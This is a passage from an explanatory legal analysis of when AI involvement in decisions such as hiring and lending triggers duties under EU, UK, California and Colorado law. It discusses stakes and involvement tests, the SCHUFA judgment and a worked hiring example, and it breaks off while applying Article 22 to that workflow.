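# When AI involvement in a decision counts as consequential under the law

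## What a legal threshold for AI decisions consists of

Banks, employers, insurers, schools and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a loan, job, policy, place or benefit. Several jurisdictions now regulate this practice, and their laws may require an organisation to tell people about the software, explain a refusal, offer human review or test the software for bias. Each law has a threshold, and these duties begin only when AI plays a large enough part in an important enough decision.

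Laws define the threshold differently. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, while a Colorado act due to take effect on 1 January 2027 covers technology used to "materially influence" a decision. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on a list of high-risk uses. A company can therefore have extensive legal duties in one place and none in another, even if it uses the same program in the same way in both.

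### Why the laws need a threshold

Organisations use software in nearly every decision they make about a person. A recruiter who reads each application herself still receives it through a spam filter, keeps it in a database and writes the rejection letter with a spell-checker running. If each of those tools triggered a notice, a right to human review and an impact assessment, those duties would apply to almost all office work. Applicants would receive so many notices that they would learn nothing from any of them.

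The duties also cost money, and California has published estimates of how much. Some 52,326 businesses fall under the state's consumer privacy act, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*. The agency wrote a package of new rules for them, including rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). In an early impact assessment, the agency (2024) acknowledged that nobody had data on how many of these businesses used ADMT in the ways the first draft of the rules would have covered. It instead used scenarios of 25%, 50% and 100%, which gave a range from 13,082 businesses to all 52,326.

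In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the draft. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* now estimates that 10% of businesses, or 5,233 firms, would have to comply with the ADMT rules. Those rules now account for about $448 million of the package's $4.8 billion cost over ten years (cybersecurity audits account for 71%), an average of roughly $86,000 for each firm that would have to comply with them. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), a law-firm blog post, put the saving on the ADMT rules at 83% compared with the previous draft.

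These numbers are rough. The agency based the 10% on its "knowledge and expertise", not a survey, and it narrowed the kinds of technology and the kinds of decision at the same time, so we can't tell from the figures how much each change saved. Still, by the agency's own estimates, a redraft took nearly 8,000 firms out of the rules even compared with the lowest of the earlier scenarios, so companies have good reason to argue over a few words in a definition.

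### The three parts

The *stakes test* is the part of a rule that sets out which decisions are important enough for the rule to cover. In Colorado, refusing someone a loan passes the test because *Senate Bill 26-189* lists financial and lending services among its seven "covered domains". Choosing which loan advertisement to show that person does not pass, because the act excludes advertising.

The *involvement test* sets how much AI must contribute to such a decision before the rule applies. Suppose a loan officer gives a program's credit score more weight than anything else, but also reads the file and is free to disagree. California's first draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), would have covered the program because it was enough that a person used the output as "a key factor" in deciding. The final regulations, quoted by the law firm Faegre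 Drinker (2025), apply only where a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". They do not cover the program if the officer knows how to interpret the score, reviews it along with the other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently.

A legal threshold also has a *unit of assessment*, which is what the test applies to. It may be a single output (a score, ranking, summary or recommendation), one AI system, one decision, or the whole workflow of human and machine steps that ends in a decision. If the bank has one program that verifies income, another that predicts default and a third that proposes a credit limit, a lawyer has to know whether to examine them separately or together. Three contributions may each look minor but together determine the decision, and an organisation may divide up a task to make each contribution look minor.

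Lawmakers seldom label this third part, the unit, so readers have to infer it from the nouns in the law. The AI Act classifies systems. In Colorado's act, the definition of covered technology depends on the effect of "an ADMT output", so the test has two units, the technology and the output. The California agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* allows an employer to combine the notices when it uses several ADMTs to make a single hiring decision. That does not settle whether tools that each fall short of the definition should count together.

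### How the consequences move the line

Crossing a threshold has different legal effects in different places. In California, it gives people the right to be notified beforehand, to get information about how the technology works and, with exceptions, to opt out of it. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). New York City requires a recent bias audit before an employer may use certain hiring tools.

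Colorado's act requires an organisation to give notice before it uses the technology. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation has thirty days to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. The person may then ask for instructions on correcting wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

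The AI Act imposes comparatively heavy obligations on high-risk systems. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database among them, and Vogel's *AI Act Update* (2026) adds technical documentation. Most of the act does not apply to systems outside the high-risk class.

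The more a law demands, the harder businesses will push to stay outside it, as happened in Colorado. In 2024 the state's legislators passed an act on "high-risk" AI systems. Technology companies warned that its requirements would drive firms out of the state, and several years of negotiation followed between those who wanted more regulation and those worried about the expense, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The 2024 act never took effect. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

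The replacement for the Colorado AI Act, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, centres on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI, pending that month, could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law's involvement test is fairly easy to meet. An AI output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. It can meet the test even if a human takes part throughout. A legislature can reasonably set a threshold this low when meeting it mostly creates duties to inform people.

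Lawmakers can raise the threshold, so that fewer decisions are covered, without making the duties heavier in exchange. In its May 2025 redraft, the California Privacy Protection Agency raised the threshold from AI being a "key factor" in a decision to the decision involving no human. It also cut the duties, for example by dropping a separate notice to people who had received an unfavourable decision. A July 2025 draft of the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) says the new definition focuses on "higher-risk" use, and that this would simplify matters for businesses and bring the state closer to other jurisdictions. The agency reserved the option of revisiting the definition.

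Changing a legal threshold can also change its exceptions. After narrowing the definition, the agency removed an exception for security, fraud prevention and safety from the opt-out rules because it considered the exception unnecessary under the new scope. A comparison of two thresholds therefore has to include their exceptions, since a broad definition with many exceptions may cover less than a narrow one with few.

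### Two opposite errors

A badly placed threshold can cover tools that do not matter or miss a system that in practice makes the decision. The spell-checker is the standard example of the first error, which drafters usually address by excluding a list of harmless technologies. California and Colorado both exclude spell-checking, calculators, databases, firewalls and spam filters, among others.

Such a list can produce the second error, because a harmless kind of tool can be used to make consequential decisions. California's *Proposed Text of Regulations* illustrated this with two businesses that might use the same spreadsheet program. In the first, a manager adds up the scores that colleagues have given to junior employees and uses the totals to decide on promotions. The agency did not count this as automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), since the spreadsheet merely organises human judgements.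 The second business runs a regression on the personal information of its best managers to find their common traits, then looks for those traits among junior staff to identify whom to promote. The agency counted this as ADMT because the calculation had replaced human judgement.

The agency later deleted the two examples but kept the principle. California excludes the listed tools only if they "do not replace human decisionmaking". Colorado's legislators attached a condition only to spreadsheets, which must require human analysis and must not use machine learning or language models. It is unclear whether the regression spreadsheet meets that condition, because people disagree about whether ordinary regression is machine learning. California's condition seems better on this point because it depends on what the tool does in the decision, so a business cannot avoid it by choosing a simpler tool.

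Software can also effectively make a decision that a person signs, if that person approves whatever it proposes. A legal test based only on whether a human was involved will miss these cases. California's three conditions for human involvement are meant to prevent this. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) have a similar aim but take a different approach. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* interprets them to mean that putting a "human in the loop" does not by itself change a system's classification, though the human's role may help to show that the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task.

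The people who draft the rules face more pressure to avoid over-coverage than under-coverage. Businesses bear the cost of over-coverage, and they can measure it and complain. Under-coverage affects people who may never learn that software turned them down, because the duty to notify them is among those that did not apply. California's estimates show this imbalance. They put the benefits of the whole package at $282 billion over ten years, but all of that comes from avoided cybercrime losses, which the agency credits to the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. For the ADMT rules, the agency estimated $448 million in costs and gave no dollar figure for benefits. It acknowledged that many benefits to individuals are hard to measure, but a regulator under pressure to cut costs will find it easier to narrow a rule whose benefits have no figure.

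### A hiring workflow as a test case

Hiring makes a good test for these laws, because employment is a decision of obvious importance and because employers now use AI at almost every stage of it. Take an employer that advertises a post and receives 1,000 applications. AI does the following:

1. It turns each CV into structured fields, such as past jobs, dates and qualifications.
2. It removes the applicants who fail set criteria, for instance a minimum number of years in a similar job.
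3. It scores the remaining applicants and ranks them.
4. It writes a summary of each remaining applicant for the recruiter.
5. After the interview, it drafts a recommendation.

A manager then signs the decision.

The employer here is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own decisions. The company that builds or sells the system is the *provider* under the AI Act and the *developer* under Colorado law. There may be one such company or several, and the employer may also have built some of the software itself. Under the Colorado General Assembly's definitions, a firm that develops a tool only for internal use is not a developer, though it is still a deployer if it uses the tool in covered decisions. A company that makes only a component can be a developer if it designs or markets the component for use in covered technology, but not if somebody else builds the component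 into such technology without the company's actual knowledge.

The distinction between provider and deployer matters to the threshold because the provider knows what it built the software to do and how it advertised it, but only the deployer knows how its recruiters use a ranking. A provider can therefore apply a test based on intended use before it sells anything, whereas a test based on actual influence requires facts from the deployer. Colorado's legislators used both tests. They defined covered technology by its use in decisions, but a developer owes documentation only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology for that kind of use.

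An employer's lawyer would want several facts that the workflow description leaves out, including whether anyone looks at the applicants removed in step 2, who chose the criteria, and whether the recruiter opens the CVs or relies on the summaries alone. The lawyer would also want to know what share of the draft recommendations the manager rejected over the past year, and whether the five steps run inside one product under one contract or in five products from unconnected makers.

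## Which decisions are important enough to be covered

Before looking into those facts, the employer's lawyer has to know which of the five steps are important enough for the law to cover. The EU, the UK, California and Colorado all count the last step, a refusal to hire. Removing an application from the pile or ranking it 400th may also count, depending on how each law words its stakes test.

| Law | Name for a covered decision | What the decision must do | Fields |
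|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No special name | Produce "legal effects" for the person, or affect them "similarly significantly" | Any |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Significant decision" | Produce a legal effect or a "similarly significant effect" | Any, though ministers can rule kinds of decision in or out |
| California privacy regulations | "Significant decision" | Result in the "provision or denial" of something in a listed field | Five |
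| Colorado SB 26-189 | "Consequential decision" | "Relate to" provision, access, eligibility, selection or compensation in a listed field, or to terms likely to limit access | Seven |

### Laws that go by the effect on the person

Article 22 of the GDPR has no list of fields in which decisions count as important enough; the test is how seriously a decision affects the person (Mondaq's *New data protection guidelines on GDPR* quotes the article's first paragraph). A decision about a loan, a phone contract or a club membership meets this test if its effect is serious enough.

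In 2017 the EU's data-protection regulators, then organised as the Article 29 Working Party, published draft guidelines known as WP251, which give examples of legal and "similarly significant" effects. Mondaq's *Profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that a legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status, such as when a public body denies a housing benefit, border officials refuse entry, or a phone company's system cuts off a customer who forgot to pay. The examples of similarly significant effects include an automatic refusal of credit online, a credit limit based on where a person lives and shops, and online recruitment without any human intervention. The list also includes two entries that are more debatable, "certain types of targeted advertising" and profiling that leads to different prices for different people.

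The same summary describes similarly significant effects as "non-trivial consequences". That seems too low a threshold, since "similarly" implies a comparison with losing a legal right. Lawyers expected the standard to matter mostly in a few fields. The privacy lawyer Eduardo Ustaran, quoted in IAPP's *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making*, named education, finance, health and housing, all of which are also on the American lists, and added that the regulators' reading would affect differential pricing too.

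The UK kept the European stakes test almost word for word in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* but rewrote the rest of the article, so meeting the test now has different consequences. The relevant provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards, including a right to contest the decision. The act also allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to declare that a given kind of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect. Ministers could use this power to add a list to the open standard, and they could exclude decisions as easily as include them.

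The general UK test covers both good and bad effects, so an automatic loan approval can also be a significant decision. Under the same act, only adverse effects count when the decision is made by police or other law-enforcement bodies.

### Laws that list the fields

California and Colorado instead list the fields covered, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk uses. Both states cover financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and Colorado adds insurance and essential government services and benefits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, note that Colorado's fields closely track those of the 2024 act, so the long fight over that act changed the duties much more than the list of fields.

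A business can check a list before it buys any software, whereas under an open standard it has to guess until a regulator or court has ruled on something similar. The drawback of a list is that the size of the effect hardly matters. The phone customer in the European example lost a service he had a contract for, but phone service is on neither American list. Yet the Colorado Department of Law's August draft of *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) counts cheque cashing as a financial service. A shop that refuses to cash a small cheque is therefore acting in a covered field, even if the customer can cash it next door.

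Some of Colorado's fields are also narrower than their names suggest. Insurers subject to the state's separate law on algorithms count as compliant with the act in their insurance business. Most of the act does not apply to Colorado hospitals and other organisations bound by federal health-privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. "Employment" means work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so it does not cover a freelancer who loses an assignment. California's definition includes independent contracting.

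The two states also treat prices differently. California's phrase "provision or denial" more clearly describes refusing to rent someone an apartment than charging them a high rent. Colorado covers differences in price and other terms if they are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny a person's access. In one of the Department of Law's draft examples, software predicts that a tenant will damage the property, so the landlord charges a deposit of two months' rent instead of one and has to disclose this as an adverse outcome.

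### What California took out

California's list was longer in the November 2024 draft, before the California Privacy Protection Agency removed insurance, criminal justice and "essential goods and services". The agency also deleted the words "access to", which matters greatly for people whom software delays or ranks low but does not refuse. Assigning work now counts only if the worker is an employee. Software that grants or refuses housing based only on vacancy and payment does not count. For education and employment, the agency changed "includes" to "means", which turned a list of examples into a complete definition.

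Under the first draft, the rules would have covered a business that profiled people for behavioural advertising, even if no significant decision followed. The agency dropped this provision and similar ones for profiling workers, students and people in public places. It then added that a significant decision "does not include advertising to a consumer". A business must still do a risk assessment for some automated processing based on systematic observation of job applicants, but that processing does not by itself give applicants a right to notice or an opt-out.

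The agency's main reason for these cuts was to make the rules simpler for businesses, the same reason it gave for narrowing its definition of ADMT. That supports having a shorter list, but it does not explain why the agency removed insurance but kept housing. The agency did not argue that being refused an insurance policy matters less than being refused a loan.

The agency also said its new definition was consistent with the GDPR and with the Colorado Privacy Act, an older law whose rules borrow the European phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" (Justia, *Code of Colorado Regulations*). The claim about the GDPR is hard to accept, because an insurer's automated refusal can affect a person as much as a lender's, and European law has no list of covered decisions from which insurance could be removed.

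### Colorado's exclusions

The main clause of Colorado's definition is very broad, covering any "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer that "relates to" selection, eligibility and so on. An earlier text by the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) required that the decision "materially affects" these things. Nearly everything an employer does with an application relates to selection, so the definition is now limited mainly by its exclusions.

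There are nine, which Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) sets out in plain language. Four of them go by subject:

- advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search and content moderation;
- cybersecurity, spam filtering, system reliability and controls on money laundering and terrorist financing;
- compliance with economic sanctions;
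- fraud prevention, including identity checks.

These four have no general condition about how much the activity affects anyone. If fraud software wrongly flags an honest borrower and the bank turns her down, the bank can argue that the act doesn't cover the flag, even if it covers the denial.

Four of the five exclusions depend on the AI's influence on the decision. They cover summaries for human review, narrow procedural tasks, routine academic administration and, most importantly, "low-stakes or routine" decisions and processes. This last group covers processes that "do not materially influence" eligibility, selection, denial, pay, pricing or access. The Colorado General Assembly gave these examples: routine scheduling, classroom personalisation, administrative routing, customer service triage, communication of decisions and workflow management. The fifth exclusion is for spreadsheets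 that people analyse by hand.

It is unclear whether these examples are always exempt or only when they have no material influence. Suppose a public agency's software sorts applications for emergency rent support into a fast queue and a slow one, and the money runs out before staff reach the slow queue. The act does not apply if administrative routing like this is always exempt. But if routing is exempt only when it has no material influence, the exemption fails, because the routing determined who got support.

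The second reading is better. The examples illustrate processes that lack material influence, so they do not cover a process that has it. The first reading would also let an employer avoid the law by labeling its screening software "workflow management". The Department of Law has not settled the point. Its August draft refers readers to the statute for the meaning of "consequential decision".

The condition also makes Colorado's stakes test depend on its involvement test. To find out whether a routine step is a consequential decision, a lawyer must know whether it materially influences selection. But the act defines "materially influence" by an output's effect on a consequential decision, which is circular. A lawyer can avoid this by starting with a decision that plainly qualifies, such as the refusal of a job, and then checking whether the routine step materially influenced it.

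The threshold for "material" influence was still in dispute at the 26 October hearing set by the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Crenshaw (2026) objected to the department's latest test on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the hearing, and expected final rules only shortly before the act takes effect.

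### Whether a step along the way is a decision

People can miss out on a job or a benefit without anyone deciding to refuse them. If a recruiter stops after fifty CVs, nobody will read the application of someone ranked 400th, even though nobody has rejected her. She is no better off than someone rejected automatically, and she may wait weeks to learn the result. By then the employer may have filled the post, and a human review would come too late to help her.

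The argument for counting such a step as a decision is strongest where the law covers only decisions in which no human was properly involved, as the GDPR, the UK act and California's rules on ADMT do for automated decisions. If the manager's sign-off is the only decision, a human made it, and the applicants whose files nobody opened have no claim. If the ranking is itself a decision, software made it alone. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit score as a decision because the lender drew strongly on it.

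Applicants in Colorado have less need to argue that a score is itself a decision, because the act applies if an output materially influenced the eventual refusal. In one of the Department of Law's draft examples, an employer gives an automated score the same weight as the interviewers' scores. The employer must then explain the score to the unsuccessful candidate, whether or not the score counts as a decision in its own right.

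CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned Colorado's regulators against reading the law so broadly that it covers shift assignments and schedule changes. Each of these decisions would then require a notice, which would bring a right to request human review and a 30-day deadline. CCIA argued that compliance staff would spend their time on trivial cases and have less for people whom an employer had rejected or dismissed.

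This argument is good for shifts, because an employer may assign them to every worker every week (and Colorado already exempts "routine scheduling"). It is weaker for hiring, because Colorado lets an organisation post the advance notice publicly, and the organisation's duties to individuals begin only after an adverse outcome. An employer that used the ranking to turn down 999 people owes 999 explanations even if only the refusal counts as a decision. Describing the ranking would make each explanation longer, but the employer would not owe any more of them.

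A harder objection is that this logic has no natural stopping point. If the ranking is a decision, the step that extracted the dates from each CV might be one too, because an error there can push someone down the list. A workable limit is to count only steps whose effects a later step can't reverse. A ranking then counts if the recruiter reads only the top fifty, because everyone below has lost their chance, but not if the recruiter reads the whole list. Similarly, putting someone in a slower queue counts if the places run out before their turn, but not if they only wait an extra day.

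Job adverts fit this measure badly. Someone who never sees an advert loses the whole opportunity, and no later step restores it, so by this measure the choice of who sees it should be covered. But an employer cannot notify a person whose name it doesn't know, or review an application that nobody sent. California and Colorado avoid this difficulty by excluding advertising. The exclusion is sensible for products such as shoes, but for jobs and housing it removes these laws' protections where software can exclude people least noticeably, although Colorado's anti-discrimination law still applies.

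### Steps 2 and 3 of the hiring workflow

Suppose the filter in step 2 removes 400 of the 1,000 applicants, step 3 ranks the other 600, and the recruiter opens the top 50 files.

Step 2 is important enough to be covered under every test. Rejection probably has no legal effect under the GDPR, because the applicant had no right to the job, but losing the opportunity is a similarly significant effect, and the regulators' examples include automatic recruitment. The result is the same under the UK wording unless ministers make regulations to the contrary. The filter meets California's test because it denies an employment opportunity, and Colorado's because it determines who is eligible for selection.

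A Colorado employer is unlikely to qualify for the "search" exclusion by calling the filter a search of its applicant database. The word appears in a list with advertising, product recommendations and content moderation, which suggests that legislators meant search engines. Crenshaw's approach is more promising for employers. He wants the state to confirm that cut-offs people set in advance are not covered technology. Many filters would then fall outside the act, and employers would not have to argue that the decision was unimportant.

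Even when a decision meets California's test, the applicant may get less protection than she expects. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households a year. A covered employer also does not have to let applicants opt out of a hiring tool if it uses the tool solely to assess their ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

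The laws differ on step 3. In the EU and the UK, whether the ranking is covered depends on how the recruiter uses it. If nobody opens the file of the applicant in 400th place, the effect on her is as serious as removal in step 2. If the recruiter read all 600 files, the rank alone would probably not have a similarly significant effect. The company that sells the ranking software cannot know in advance how the recruiter will use the ranking.

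In California the employer has a better defence. It can argue that a rank neither provides nor denies a job, and that the only significant decision is the manager's final approval. The applicant can reply that a cut-off at fifty denied the job to everyone ranked below it. Her reply is fair, but the deleted words "access to" would have made it much stronger.

Colorado's wording favours the applicant. A ranking is a "determination" that relates to selection, whether or not the recruiter reads the whole list. To rely on the exclusion for routine processes, the employer would have to show that the ranking did not materially influence who was selected, which will be difficult if the recruiter opened only the top fifty files.

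## Decisions based solely on automated processing

The word "solely" sets the GDPR's threshold for how far a decision must be automated. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. These include decisions based on profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or reliability.

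An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Quebec's privacy law for businesses similarly covers decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing of personal information. Since September 2023, a business that makes such a decision has had to tell the person affected that it was automated. On request, the business must also explain the main factors behind the decision and let the person put their case to an employee who can review it. The law sets no minimum for how serious a decision's effects must be, so it covers trivial decisions too, but it does not forbid automated decisions.

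The European wording goes back to Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It required member states to grant a right against decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated such things as a person's work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. Explaining its draft in 1992, the Commission warned that a computer's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. Yet on its face, the final text protects someone only when no person takes part in the decision.

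### A ban or a right to object

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids these decisions or only lets people object to them. The EU's data-protection regulators treated it as a ban in their 2017 draft guidelines. Their critics pointed out that the article uses the word "right" and is in the same chapter as rights that people have to exercise, such as the right to have data erased. The difference is large for a job applicant, because she can hardly object to the use of software if she doesn't know about it.

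The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, sided with the regulators in the SCHUFA case (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). It held that Article 22(1) is a "prohibition in principle", which an organisation can infringe even if nobody has complained. The court gave little reasoning for this reading, but the exceptions support it. People who fall under the contract or consent exception can already demand that a human intervene. If everyone else had only a right to object, they would have hardly any more protection, and the exceptions would serve little purpose.

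### How one signature could remove the protection

Even a ban is easy to avoid if "solely" has its most literal meaning. The argument runs as follows:

1. Article 22 applies only to a decision based solely on automated processing.
2. "Solely" means that no human takes any part in the decision.
3. A manager who signs a refusal takes part in it, even if she signs whatever the software proposes.
4. Her signature therefore takes the refusal outside Article 22.

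If a person spends a few seconds on an otherwise automated decision, the applicant gets the same result but loses the protection for decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, says this qualification had "long been a concern". The word "exclusively" in Quebec's law is open to the same argument.

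The rules on solely automated decisions may still apply when a person signs the final decision. One argument is that a token signature doesn't count as human involvement, which depends on what makes involvement real. Another is that software may already have made an earlier decision that nobody signed, and the Court of Justice took this approach in SCHUFA.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies businesses with information on consumers' creditworthiness, including a score that predicts how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded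 as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who declined to act. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

If SCHUFA's score was not itself a decision, OQ could not get a proper explanation from anybody. The GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA knew the logic but said it had decided nothing. The lender, which had made a decision, generally would not know the logic. The Court of Justice of the EU called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation.

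The court therefore held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. It considered each part of Article 22(1) separately. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The "solely" requirement was met because software alone calculated the score. The lender's conduct was relevant only to the effect on the applicant, and on that point the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

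Read literally, "solely" excludes any decision in which a bank employee took part. After SCHUFA, the employee's participation is evidence about how much the score influenced the outcome, so the test for scores is now one of degree. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as applying even if humans took part at the bank, because they followed the score in almost all cases.

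The judgment also shifts the test from the lender to the company that supplies the score. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, conclude that a credit agency engages in automated decision-making when lenders rely heavily on its scores. The agency then needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought only one provision of German law could provide one, and had serious doubts about that provision because it regulates the use of scores, not their production. The Court of Justice left the matter to the Wiesbaden court. The German government proposed a new provision on scoring in 2024, but parliament did not pass it before an early election ended its term.

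### What "draws strongly" leaves open

A supplier of scores cannot tell from its own software whether it is making automated decisions, because that depends on how its customers use the scores. Suppose one bank refuses nearly everybody below a certain score, while another treats the same score as one factor among ten. The supplier makes an automated decision about the first bank's applicants, but perhaps not about the second's. It can ask its customers to promise not to rely strongly on the score, but the promise should not help the supplier if they rely strongly on it anyway, since the court looked at what banks do with the score.

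It is also unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly". The court also wrote of a "determining role", which sounds more demanding, and the only evidence before it was the phrase "in almost all cases". A bank that refuses 97 of 100 low-scoring applicants presumably meets the test, but it is unclear whether a bank that refuses 60 does. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice to decide whether a score is a decision, so it did not need to set a minimum.

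A high refusal rate is also imperfect evidence that a bank relied on the score. The bank might examine each applicant's income and debts itself and reach the same answer as the score 97 times. To determine whether the bank relied on the score, a court would need records of what happened when staff disagreed with it, or of how the bank treated applicants with similar finances but different scores, and an applicant doesn't have these records.

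The finding helps applicants because it concerned only low scores, and the court did not require that a good score also secure the loan. A score used only to reject applicants can therefore qualify, even if people decide every remaining case.

Several scores are harder. If a bank buys three and an employee weighs them together, each supplier can argue that the bank did not draw strongly on its score in particular. If software combines them and nobody reviews the result, the bank's own refusal is solely automated and Article 22 applies to the bank. But the applicant may then face the old gap again, because the bank doesn't know how each supplier arrived at its number. (How several stages of profiling add up is a larger problem, which goes beyond this judgment.)

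It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to a score that an organisation produces and uses itself. The court ruled on a score that one company passes to another, and it worried about the missing explanation because three parties were involved. An employer that runs its own scoring software has access to both the decision and the logic behind the score. Still, the court's broad concept of a decision does not depend on the number of companies involved, and a narrower reading would give lenders an incentive to bring their scoring in-house.

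### National cases and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian case supports the wider reading. The country's public employment service planned to use software to sort jobseekers by their estimated chances of finding work. A lower court found no automated decision because advisers would have the last word. In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling and sent the case back. It held that the advisers' final say did not rule out an automated decision if the calculated chances largely determined how they classified people. Unlike in SCHUFA, where one company sold a score to another, the employment service was to use the result itself.

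Regulators have also pursued simpler cases, in which no human signed off on the decision. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain adequately, when customers asked, why its software had rejected their credit card applications despite their good credit.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated the customer's finances as inadequate. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, because the person must be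 able to understand the explanation. Telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result might be enough.

The company cannot refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret, as SCHUFA did with OQ. It must submit the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Although the judgment doesn't clarify "strongly", it makes the upstream test more useful to applicants, because the supplier must now explain the score intelligibly, not just provide the number. It may also help them with the problem of proof, but only partly, because the supplier can explain how it calculated a score but not how much weight the lender gave it.

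### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposed text dropped the language of rights and provided that a significant decision "may be" based solely on automated processing only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, saw this as a move away from the general ban. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

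The new sentence structure probably matters less than these critics suggest, because "may, only where" still forbids whatever the exceptions do not allow. The change to the contract exception was more serious. At present, an organisation has trouble showing that automation is "necessary" for a contract if a person could take the decision instead. The Commission's text would have removed that objection by applying the exception whether or not a person could take the decision. It is hard to see how much "necessary" would then still limit the exception.

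The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, resisted the new structure but accepted much of the easing. The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions and the wording about rights. A recital in the explanatory preamble would nevertheless state that an organisation need not show that only software could take the decision. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), follows the same approach.

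The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations with Parliament can begin once Parliament has settled its own. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a draft report by two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions in an earlier civil-liberties draft. But members have tabled many amendments, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking*. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime. The Commission's text and the Council drafts all keep the word "solely", so the SCHUFA test would probably survive under either version.

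### The hiring workflow under Article 22

The first step of the workflow, turning CVs into structured fields, decides nothing by itself. The filter that comes next is the workflow's clearest case of a decision based solely on automated processing. It removes 400 of the 1,000 applicants, and if nobody looks at them, software alone has rejected them. This holds even if a person chose the criteria, because only software determined that a particular applicant failed them.

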